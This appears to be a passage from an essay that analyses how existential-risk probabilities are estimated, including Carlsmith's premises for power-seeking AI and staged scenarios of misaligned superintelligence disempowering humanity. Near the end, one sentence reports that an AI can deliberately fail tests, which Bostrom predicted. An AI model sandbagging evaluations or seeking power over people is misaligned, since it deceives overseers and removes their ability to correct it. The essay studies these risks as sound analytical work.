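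Beard and colleagues recommend structured discussion, such as the Delphi technique. In Delphi, experts give estimates and reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, people with extreme views have to justify them, and everyone can then revise their estimates. Such discussion can bring out people's reasons but cannot supply missing evidence. The Persuasion Tournament later used a similar process, which had little effect on the disagreement about AI.

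They also suggest reporting how likely something is separately from how confident one is in that judgement, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. This would be easier to adopt, and a confidence column in Ord's table, with "high" beside asteroids and "low" beside AI, would answer much of the complaint about false precision.

Seth Baum replied to the review in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He points out that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so researchers cannot use past cases to quantify the risk. They can still use records of smaller events, as they do with asteroids, or use humanity's long survival to set an upper limit on the risk. Neither approach helps much with new dangers.

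### Whether governments should use the numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster might justify such a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past events, as an insurer uses past accidents to estimate a driver's risk, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. The second is to calculate the probability from a theory, but nobody has a suitable theory of how AI will develop. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

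A good track record alone would not make these feelings trustworthy. In one thought experiment, one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event and reports it. Another also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 per cent, even when the truth is one in a million. If the true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare dangers ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

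Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. These suspicions are reasonable, though nobody has measured the size of the effect. Their argument about scoring rules is weaker. They say the rules encourage an uncertain forecaster to choose the high end of her range, because the penalty for calling something impossible is infinite if it then happens. But as they concede in a note, she gets the best expected score by reporting the average of her range. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or one in a million, the average is about 0.5 per cent, which is the right number for an expected-value calculation even though it looks high.

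Their objection is mainly political. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that "experts feel that the risk is 10 per cent" is a poor one. They do not object to such forecasts as academic work, and they think forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects could help governments. They also advise anyone who uses the extinction estimates to trust superforecasters over AI experts. This advice looks worse now that the experts have done better than the superforecasters on the tournament's early questions about AI, although those questions were not about extinction.

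Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI Snake Oil, asked whether uncertainty also weakens their own position. Their essay says that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that. They reply that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. This is a defensible political principle, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

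Defenders of forecasting also reply that refusing to state a probability only hides the guess. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and reduce the probability of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The rule is worth its cost if the probability without it is above 1 in 10,000. An official who accepts these figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower, whether or not she states one. Stating it at least lets other people argue with it.

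This reply shows that officials cannot avoid guessing, but not that a forecaster's guess is better than theirs. A published number also carries more authority than a private hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters should explain their methods and evidence, which many forecasters would accept. The remaining disagreement is over what a government should do when the explanation is weak. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk from AI is negligible. Englander agreed, but added that the policies should also be good if the risk is high.

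### Bostrom's largest calculation

Uncertainty about a probability matters less if the stakes are so large that almost any probability would justify acting. In his 2013 article, Bostrom estimates that if future minds run on computers, the future could contain at least 10⁵⁴ years of subjective life. He supposes that this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and that someone reduces existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". He concludes that this reduction is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives.

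The reduction is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰. Multiplying everything together gives

10⁵⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³².

Bostrom's calculation gives 10³² years of life, or 10³⁰ lives if a life lasts a century. His printed comparison comes to 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ lives, which is too small by a factor of ten billion. The factor appears to be a trillion if years are mistaken for lives. Participants in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, an EA Forum discussion, started from 10⁵² lives and found the same gap.

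The mistake does not damage the argument, because correcting it makes reducing risk even more valuable. Even if Bostrom had erred by the same factor in the other direction, the answer would still have been ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. A defender can call this robustness, but it also means that almost nothing anyone could learn about a particular project would change the answer, as long as the project reduces the risk at all. Nobody can measure a risk reduction of 10⁻²⁰ or tell it apart from an equally small increase.

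### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

In the puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if the victim refuses. The victim puts the chance that the threat is real at one in 10²⁰. The stranger then says that 10³⁰ people will be harmed. The expected number of people harmed is now 10¹⁰, so a victim who maximises expected value should pay. If the victim thinks the threat is even less likely, the stranger can name a bigger number.

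The comparison is somewhat unfair to Bostrom. The mugger makes up the stakes, while Bostrom estimates them from how much computation the matter and energy within reach could support. But he only supposes the 10⁻²⁰ reduction in risk, as the mugger's victim only supposes a probability. The comparison doesn't apply to Ord's estimate of one in six, which is not a tiny probability. Someone can doubt that estimate, but an argument based on it doesn't need astronomical stakes to work.

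Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that makes people vulnerable to the mugger. On this view, any chance, however small, is better than a given certain benefit if the possible outcome is good enough. The view is hard to reject, although it sounds absurd. Suppose that someone can either save one life for certain or accept a 99.9 per cent chance of saving a million. Most people would take the chance. Suppose the next gamble offers a slightly smaller chance of saving a million times as many people, and so on. After about 20,700 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is one in a billion. To be consistent, a person who prefers saving the one life to this last gamble must refuse one of the steps, although each looks well worth taking.

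One response is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, but this can exclude small risks and benefits that matter in total. A driver who ignored every risk below one in a million might never wear a seat belt on a short trip, even though the risks add up over a lifetime. Similarly, many people working on existential risk could each make a tiny difference but together make a worthwhile one.

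### Karnofsky's correction

Holden Karnofsky argued instead that the mugger's victim has miscalculated the expected value. He explained why in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a post for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. Few people would choose a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars over one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. They assume that most restaurants are mediocre, and three reviews are too few to overturn that assumption.

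The assumption is what statisticians call a prior, a belief about a quantity before seeing the new estimate. Suppose that the prior has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and that a new estimate *X* has an error with standard deviation *e*. If both follow the normal, or bell-shaped, curve, the corrected estimate is the average of the two, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

corrected estimate = (*m*/*s*² + *X*/*e*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

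Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the new estimate is 10. If the estimate's standard error is 0.1, the corrected value is 9.9. If the standard error is 1, the corrected value is 5, and if it is 10, the corrected value is about 0.1.

For the mugging, Karnofsky assumes that the error is as large as the estimate. The formula then gives *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is just under 1/*X*. A threat worth 10 counts for about 0.1 and a threat worth 1,000 for about 0.001, so the mugger weakens the threat by naming a bigger number. Karnofsky also points out that the common practice of multiplying a wild estimate by a small chance that it is right, such as 0.01 per cent, can be far too generous. The product still grows with the estimate, whereas the corrected value shrinks.

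The result depends heavily on the prior. For quantities like Bostrom's, which could be wrong by many powers of ten, it makes more sense to apply the formula to the exponents. Suppose someone estimates that an action is worth 10³⁰ times as much as a typical one, with an error of ten powers of ten. If actions usually vary in value by about one power of ten, the corrected exponent is 30/101, or about 0.3, which makes the action about twice as valuable as a typical one. If they vary by ten powers of ten, the corrected exponent is 15, which makes the action a thousand trillion times as valuable. Nobody has the data to determine which prior is right for attempts to save humanity.

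Ord objected in the comments on the post. He agreed that people should adjust rough estimates towards a prior, but denied that a normal or log-normal curve was the right prior for the mugging. A normal curve gives extremely large values almost no probability. With a prior that gives them more, the adjustment might not shrink a huge estimate towards nothing. The objection is serious because Karnofsky's result depends on the shape of the curve he chose, and a few actions in history have mattered enormously more than most.

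Karnofsky relied only partly on the formula. He wrote that he had more confidence in his intuitions and could not usefully state his own prior. He preferred to look for several unrelated reasons that support the same conclusion. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post and later co-founded Anthropic, commented that expected value may be the right goal even though explicit calculations of it are often misleading in practice.

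Coverage Critic (2019) discusses the fix in connection with the "optimizer's curse", the tendency of the highest of many uncertain estimates to be too high. The blog uses the phrase "wrong-way reduction" for a solution that replaces a hard problem with a harder one. The phrase fairly describes asking a donor who cannot estimate one project's value to find the correct prior for all such projects. But even without a precise prior, the correction gives a good reason to trust Bostrom's 10³⁰ much less than a well-measured estimate of a thousand lives.

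### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad objects to a different part of the calculation, arguing that surviving this century does not secure the centuries after it. Bostrom multiplies a small reduction in risk by the value of the whole future, but current projects mostly reduce the risk we face now.

Suppose that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and that each century humanity survives is worth *v*. The chance of surviving the first *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the expected value of the future is

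*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gets this century's value and whatever follows, which is worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

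The risk cancels out because, when *r* is higher, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter in the same proportion. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only *v*, the value of one century. If a century contains ten billion lives and the risk is one in six, lowering it by Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰ is worth less than a billionth of a life.

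The cancellation depends on both risk and value staying the same from century to century. If each century is instead worth *v* more than the one before, the gain becomes *fv*/*r*. At a risk of one in six, that is six times the gain under constant value, but still far from astronomical.

The usual reply is that humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, and that the risk will later fall. Suppose this century's risk is one in six and every later century's is 1 in 10,000. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then adds about 167 centuries to humanity's expected future, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at one in six. But the gain is this large only if the high risk ends soon. If it lasts for another 20 centuries before it falls, humanity has less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving them, and the same cut adds only about four and a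 half centuries.

Ord argues that such a dangerous period cannot last more than a handful of centuries, because either humanity reduces the risk or it fails to survive. This is true if the risk is as high as he thinks, but since the period could end in extinction, he needs a separate reason to expect success before he can conclude that the future is likely to be long. Asteroids are an encouraging precedent, since within a few decades of realising that they could cause mass extinctions, astronomers had found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth ones between 1 and 10 kilometres across. But the risk from asteroids was small to begin with, and new inventions were not adding to it.

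## Arguments with many steps

Most of macrostrategy's practical conclusions depend on several claims that all have to be true. To find the probability that three claims are all true, multiply the probability of the first by that of the second given the first, and then by that of the third given the first two:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

If an argument has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, its conclusion is about 11 per cent likely. If each step is 50 per cent likely, the figure falls to about 0.1 per cent. A reader can find every step plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. A long argument can be reliable if each step is nearly certain. An engineer's calculation with 100 steps, each 99.9 per cent certain, is about 90 per cent likely to be right.

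*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the multiplication works even if the steps affect one another, provided that each probability takes the earlier steps as given. The programmer Jeff Kaufman does this in *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, which is about freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. A cryonics company is likely to fail if society collapses, so Kaufman's figure for the company's failure covers only cases in which society survives.

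In his 2014 GiveWell post *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, Holden Karnofsky uses another cryonics argument, by Robin Hanson, as a warning. He says Hanson set out ten propositions that together imply a person should sign up for cryonics, and gave each a probability between 50 and 80 per cent. A writer at Econlib, an economics website, compares the argument to the Drake equation, which multiplies seven quantities to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy people could communicate with.

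Karnofsky argues that one bad number can ruin such a calculation. Suppose all ten propositions look 80 per cent likely, which gives 11 per cent overall, but the probability of one of them is actually 1 in 100,000. The true answer is then about 1.3 in a million, some 80,000 times lower. The answer would be about as far off if Hanson had forgotten a condition that was just as unlikely. Smaller errors also compound when they are all in the same direction. If every proposition is 70 per cent likely rather than 80, the answer falls from 11 per cent to under 3.

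### Joe Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, divided the case for worrying about AI into six premises covering the period up to 2070. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

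| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
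| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each figure. He has some doubt about the second premise because companies might get what they want from collections of specialised programs that do no planning. On the fourth, he expects smaller accidents to give warning but is pessimistic about international cooperation. He gives the fifth only 40 per cent because $1 trillion is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control.

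He calls the resulting 5 per cent "highly-unstable". When he put low and high estimates into every step, the answer ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. In May 2022, a year after he released the report, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. Raising the first five figures modestly, to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent, is enough to double the product. His second figure already looks low, because AI companies now compete to sell agents that make and carry out plans.

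Carlsmith also worried that the number of premises might affect the answer. People hesitate to call anything 98 per cent likely, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admits that this is a weak test, because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six.

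Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, used the same three premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He gave them probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent, and thought that result a little low. The number of steps cannot explain the gap between 5 and 77 per cent. Soares expects dangerous AI to come sooner and be much harder to control than Carlsmith does, and multiplying the probabilities doesn't show whether he is right.

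### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing the stages that lead to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to conclude that the outcome is very unlikely. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him about a 50 per cent chance at each, which multiplies to about 2 per cent. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets implied about 75 per cent.

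Yudkowsky thinks such forecasters make three mistakes. They do not really imagine a world in which the earlier stages have happened, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and favour middling probabilities. These mistakes let a sceptic make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

A simple model shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 per cent chance at every stage, or weak, with a 10 per cent chance. Before the race, the chance of passing any given stage is 50 per cent. Multiplying six of these gives 1.6 per cent. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong and will probably pass the rest. The correct answer is

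½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27 per cent,

which is 17 times higher. A candidate who has passed four stages is almost certainly strong, and has an 81 per cent chance of passing two more.

But if the stages are like tosses of a coin known to be fair, 1.6 per cent is correct. Four heads in a row don't change the odds for the next two tosses, so Yudkowsky's reply fails. It works only to the extent that some common cause links the stages and the forecaster has ignored it.

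Silver's forecast is suggestive but not conclusive evidence. Events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. Traders in the markets had also seen months of polls, debates and votes by March, so only part of the gap between 25 and 75 per cent can come from Silver's failure to imagine Trump's early success. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry, accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015. It also mentions that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so the sixth stage was unnecessary.

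Yudkowsky called Kaufman's cryonics calculation a "ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. This was unfair to Kaufman, who replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had looked for other routes to success and found none nearly as likely. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of Yudkowsky's text defended part of the criticism. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3 per cent chance that a company would successfully freeze a person and keep them frozen. If a company did manage this, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, and in that world scientists would also be more likely to learn how to revive people. Kaufman used around 30 probabilities, and few people could rethink each one in light of all the others.

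Another commenter, who had taken part in a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages "all the time", so Yudkowsky's advice never to do it is too sweeping. Carlsmith, who knew of the fallacy when he wrote his report, makes the better point that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is preferable. Someone who estimates the risk from AI in a single guess may forget how many things have to happen first.

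Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, brought the same charge against the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger gave a 90 per cent chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30 per cent that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned, 30 per cent that better methods then fail too, 40 per cent that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80 per cent that they are able to defeat humanity. These multiply to 2.6 per cent. (The blogger called even that figure insane and urged readers to work on the problem.)

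The blogger had stated that each figure took the earlier ones as given. Harms answers that saying so isn't enough. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than the blogger expected, so better methods are more likely to fail too. Suppose the third figure should be 60 per cent, and the fourth should be as well, because people who failed twice to notice or fix the problem may not react well to a near miss. The product then becomes 7.8 per cent, three times as high. Nobody has evidence that settles these figures, so Harms has shown where the estimate may be too low, but not by how much.

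His complaint about other routes is easier to assess. The five stages leave out people who deliberately use an obedient AI to cause a catastrophe. The blogger had separately given this 8 per cent, so on his own figures the omitted route is three times as likely as the chain. The 2.6 per cent covers only misaligned AI, and is much too low as an estimate of the chance that AI will destroy or disempower humanity by any route.

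Forecasters can include other routes by adding them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI as

*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Here *p*₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, *p*₂ that it takes over, *p*₃ that it is misaligned, and *p*₄ that an aligned AI leads to disaster anyway because people cannot correct it. With made-up values of 80, 50, 40 and 30 per cent, the route through misaligned AI has a probability of 16 per cent and the route through aligned AI 7.2 per cent. Someone who counted only the first would miss nearly a third of the risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* applies the same rule to outcomes without a sudden catastrophe, such as people gradually and permanently losing their influence. A forecaster who leaves these out is assuming that their probability is zero. Carlsmith treats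 his 5 per cent as a lower bound for this reason, and would add a percentage point or two for cases of power-seeking that do not fit all six premises.

The same mistake can also make a disaster look too likely, as the EA Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. Someone who lists ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each a modest-looking 10 per cent ends up with a 65 per cent chance of catastrophe. Harms gives a similar example, in which humanity has to survive each of the next hundred years of superintelligence. A forecaster who thinks a 99 per cent chance of survival sounds reasonable for each year ends up with a 63 per cent chance of doom. Dividing either outcome, disaster or survival, into many required steps tends to make that outcome look unlikely. A forecaster can do the estimate both ways, and if the two answers disagree,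 at least one set of figures is wrong.

### When the argument itself is wrong

FHI's researchers made their own contribution to this problem in 2008. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider what to believe after reading a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the probability only on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the probability that matters is

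P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe would still have only a one in a thousand chance if there were one. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The catastrophe is a thousand times more likely than the report's estimate of one in a billion, and nearly all of this probability comes from the chance that the report's argument is mistaken. A reader should therefore look for errors in the argument instead of wasting time checking the estimate's decimal places.

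Such arguments probably fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical journals which suggests that editors would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time, although they know that lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly slips in rounding or copying.

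Ord and colleagues separate three places where an argument can fail: its general theory, its model of the particular case, and its calculations. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The physicists' mistake about the Castle Bravo bomb was in their model, so better arithmetic would not have prevented it.

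The weak point of the method is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, which in the example is a guess. If the guess were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the final answer would be about two in a billion, and the chance of error would hardly matter. Ord and colleagues accept that people are highly unlikely to get accurate values for these terms. A sensible starting point is the probability it was reasonable to assign to the catastrophe before anyone made the argument, but for a new technology that probability may itself be in dispute.

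A second, independent argument helps a great deal. The paper's test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might produce something able to destroy the Earth. Physicists had theoretical reasons to think this impossible, and could also point out that cosmic rays have caused equally violent collisions throughout the Earth's history without destroying it. If each of two such arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. With the other figures from the example, the probability of catastrophe falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. But flaws are seldom completely unrelated, because the same people often make both arguments and use the same physics.

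The formula applies to confident predictions of catastrophe as well as to confident reassurance. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 99.99 per cent. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that his reasoning is flawed, and that the risk is 10 per cent if it is. The overall risk is then about 91 per cent, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises 900-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11, though a government that accepted the 91 per cent figure would be just as alarmed. The same adjustment changes Carlsmith's estimate only slightly, from 5 per cent to 6.5 per cent, assuming a one in ten chance of a flaw and a risk of 20 per cent if there is one.

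Sceptical forecasts about AI can be just as vulnerable to this objection. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies the probabilities of a series of conditional steps, ranging from 16 to 95 per cent, and estimates a 0.4 per cent chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. It calls even 3 per cent unlikely. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the list of steps is badly wrong, perhaps because some are unnecessary, and such AI would then have a 30 per cent chance of arriving in time, the estimate rises to 3.4 per cent, more than eight times the original. A very small probability calculated from a long chain of steps is weak evidence that something won't happen.

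### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In a 2014 post, Karnofsky concludes that people should not base a decision on any single chain of reasoning. The post generalises his 2011 argument that donors should shrink wild estimates towards a prior. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into questions, takes a best guess at each and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the person considers what to do from several perspectives and limits the weight of the uncertain ones, however dramatic their implications.

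His example compares two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea, and Charity B does basic research to make it more likely that people eventually settle space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar and then corrects for doubts. For Charity A, the estimate falls by half because the evidence may be overstated, and by half again in case the organisation is less competent than it looks. For Charity B, it falls by 95 per cent because the calculation is speculative, then by 75 per cent for doubts about competence, by 80 per cent because experts prefer Charity A, and by another 95 per cent because charities like A have a better record.

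These cuts leave a quarter of the estimate for Charity A and one eight-thousandth of the estimate for Charity B. Charity B therefore still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times Charity A's. Anyone who thinks settling space would allow trillions of future lives will easily reach such a figure, so the corrections don't change the decision.

A cluster thinker considers the same facts and chooses Charity A. The estimate for Charity A is good and probably not far wrong. Charity A also seems to be the better organisation, experts favour it, and similar charities have done well. The calculation for Charity B counts in B's favour, but only as one uncertain point. In Karnofsky's words, an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as fighting poverty "receives no more weight" than an argument that it is 10 times as promising.

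He gives several reasons to expect better decisions from this. Successful forecasting systems combine many models, and if one model gave an answer 10 billion times larger than the rest, a programmer would suspect a bug. A drunk person who has worked out an excellent reason to jump from a height should follow the normal rule and stay put rather than try to correct the calculation, because the same impaired brain would do the correcting. Similarly, nobody has much practice at reasoning about humanity's long-term future, and the people who study it may also overestimate their own judgement.

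Cluster thinking has weaknesses too. Three of Charity A's advantages may be one advantage counted three times. Experts may favour it because similar charities have a good record, and it may look well run because vaccination is old and well understood. Counting these as separate perspectives is the same mistake as treating linked stages as independent. The limit on an argument's weight is also hard to justify precisely. A cluster thinker can concede that an argument has no obvious flaw and still give it little weight, which Karnofsky admits sounds like a way to end the conversation. He says the other person can still make progress by reducing the argument's uncertainty or finding different arguments for the same conclusion.

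Karnofsky also concedes that sequence thinking is better for discovering things, and that the world needs more of it than it needs cluster thinking. Other people can inspect a chain of reasoning and attack particular links. Such reasoning can lead to conclusions that experts and common sense would have ruled out, and it often gives people a deeper understanding of a subject once they have studied it long enough. Karnofsky himself had resisted several ideas as naive chains of logic, but changed his mind after learning how much research lay behind them. These included the views of people concerned with the long-term future about which global catastrophes to fear most.

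This concession covers much of what FHI did. The institute's researchers mostly proposed and examined ideas, and Karnofsky recommends long chains of reasoning for that work. His objection applies when someone acts on such a chain before other people have tested it. He thinks that a new idea usually contains an insight but is unlikely to be right in its first form, so promoting it for others to criticise can do good, while quietly acting on it may do harm. He also thinks that the worse the proposed means, the more robust the case for the ends should be. By that standard, the reasoning behind worldwide surveillance would have to be far stronger than the reasoning behind a study of laboratory accidents.

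### Galaxy brain resistance

In *Galaxy brain resistance* (November 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a test for whole styles of argument. "Galaxy-brained" is internet slang for an argument so clever that it has lost touch with common sense. Buterin asks how hard it is to abuse a style of thinking to defend something the speaker had already decided on for other reasons. He writes that "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing", and compares the test to falsifiability.

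Long chains of subjective probabilities do badly on this test. Carlsmith got 5 per cent and Soares got 77 per cent from the same three premises, and neither broke any rule of probability. Both were sincere, but a dishonest person could have chosen a number in advance and worked backwards to the steps. Bostrom's calculation with 10⁵⁴ years of life does worse, because people can use it to justify almost any project they say will reduce existential risk, even when their projects are opposites. The fossil bound on natural extinction does well, because nobody can use 200,000 years of human survival to argue that asteroids and volcanoes have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone this century.

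As defences, Buterin recommends keeping some moral rules that no clever argument about consequences may override, and avoiding incentives that distort one's reasoning. He advises people who want to work on AI safety not to join a company that is speeding up progress towards fully autonomous AI. Someone who wants such a job can easily build a chain of plausible steps in its favour: the company will go ahead anyway, a careful employee is better than a careless one, and influence inside the company will matter later. Every step may be true, but the salary and prestige would make the conclusion attractive even if a step were false, and they make it harder for the person to notice the error.

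Low resistance to abuse is a reason to check an argument more carefully, but it does not make the conclusion false. A filter that is too strict also blocks strange conclusions that are true. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 strange conclusions are true, and that a filter stops 95 per cent of the false ones and half of the true ones. It lets through 45 false conclusions and 50 true ones, which raises the share that are true from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent, but it also blocks 50 true conclusions. If one of those was a warning about a real catastrophe, the harm from blocking it could outweigh the benefit of blocking all the false ones.

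Karnofsky recognised this drawback long before Buterin wrote. He thought people in effective altruism often gave too little weight to what is normal, but that most people in the world gave it "far too much". He accepted that respecting what is normal can lead people to go along with very harmful beliefs. Buterin's moral rules avoid some of this danger, since a person can keep a promise or refuse to harm others without dismissing unusual ideas.

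A filter can also be stricter for some uses of an idea than for others. In 2014, Bostrom concluded through a chain of reasoning that an AI might fail tests on purpose. Many sensible people would have dismissed that reasoning as science fiction, but testing the idea required only some researchers, a computer and an AI model, and it turned out to be right. If governments put everyone under surveillance before a dangerous invention appears, and the reasoning behind that policy is wrong, the policy would do far more harm than a failed test and would be hard to undo.

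## New considerations that reverse the advice

Doubt usually makes a project look less valuable without making it look harmful. If a donor expects a project to save 1,000 lives and then cuts the estimate by 95 per cent out of caution, the project is still expected to save 50. Karnofsky's correction for wild estimates has much the same effect. But a new argument might show that the project will cause more deaths than it prevents, and then someone who wants to help should try to stop it. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an argument doesn't protect against this, because the calculation includes only the steps somebody has thought of.

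In his 2014 talk, Bostrom gave the example of a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that people no longer have to type in every address. This saves everyone a little time. But the department may be helping to bring about advanced AI, and Bostrom guessed that AI should arrive a little more slowly. If he is right, the list may have made the world slightly worse.

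### The nanotechnology ladder

In his longer example, Bostrom considers whether to support more funding for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the molecular scale. Parts of the example come from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. The table follows the wording of Bostrom's slides.

| Step | New consideration | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy | Fund it |
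| 2 | It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction | Do not fund it |
| 3 | Somebody will develop it anyway, and irresponsible people would make it more dangerous | Fund it |
| 4 | Responsible people are already ahead, so extra money only shortens the time to prepare | Do not add funding |
| 5 | Nobody will prepare seriously until a huge project is under way, and an early project takes longer | Push as hard as possible |
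| 6 | Superintelligence or worldwide surveillance, if it came first, could remove the danger | Oppose extra funding |
| 7 | Opposition would alienate scientists whose cooperation matters more | Do not oppose it |

The argument for starting early is the least obvious. Suppose a nanotechnology project launched now would take 30 years, while one launched in 20 years would take only 15 because it could build on better technology. Waiting would delay nanotechnology by five years. But if people prepare only while a project is running, waiting would halve their preparation time.

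The argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology is that superintelligence might protect humanity from nanotechnology, which would not make superintelligence any safer in return. This argument relies on the technological completion conjecture, since it assumes that people can choose only the order in which dangerous technologies arrive.

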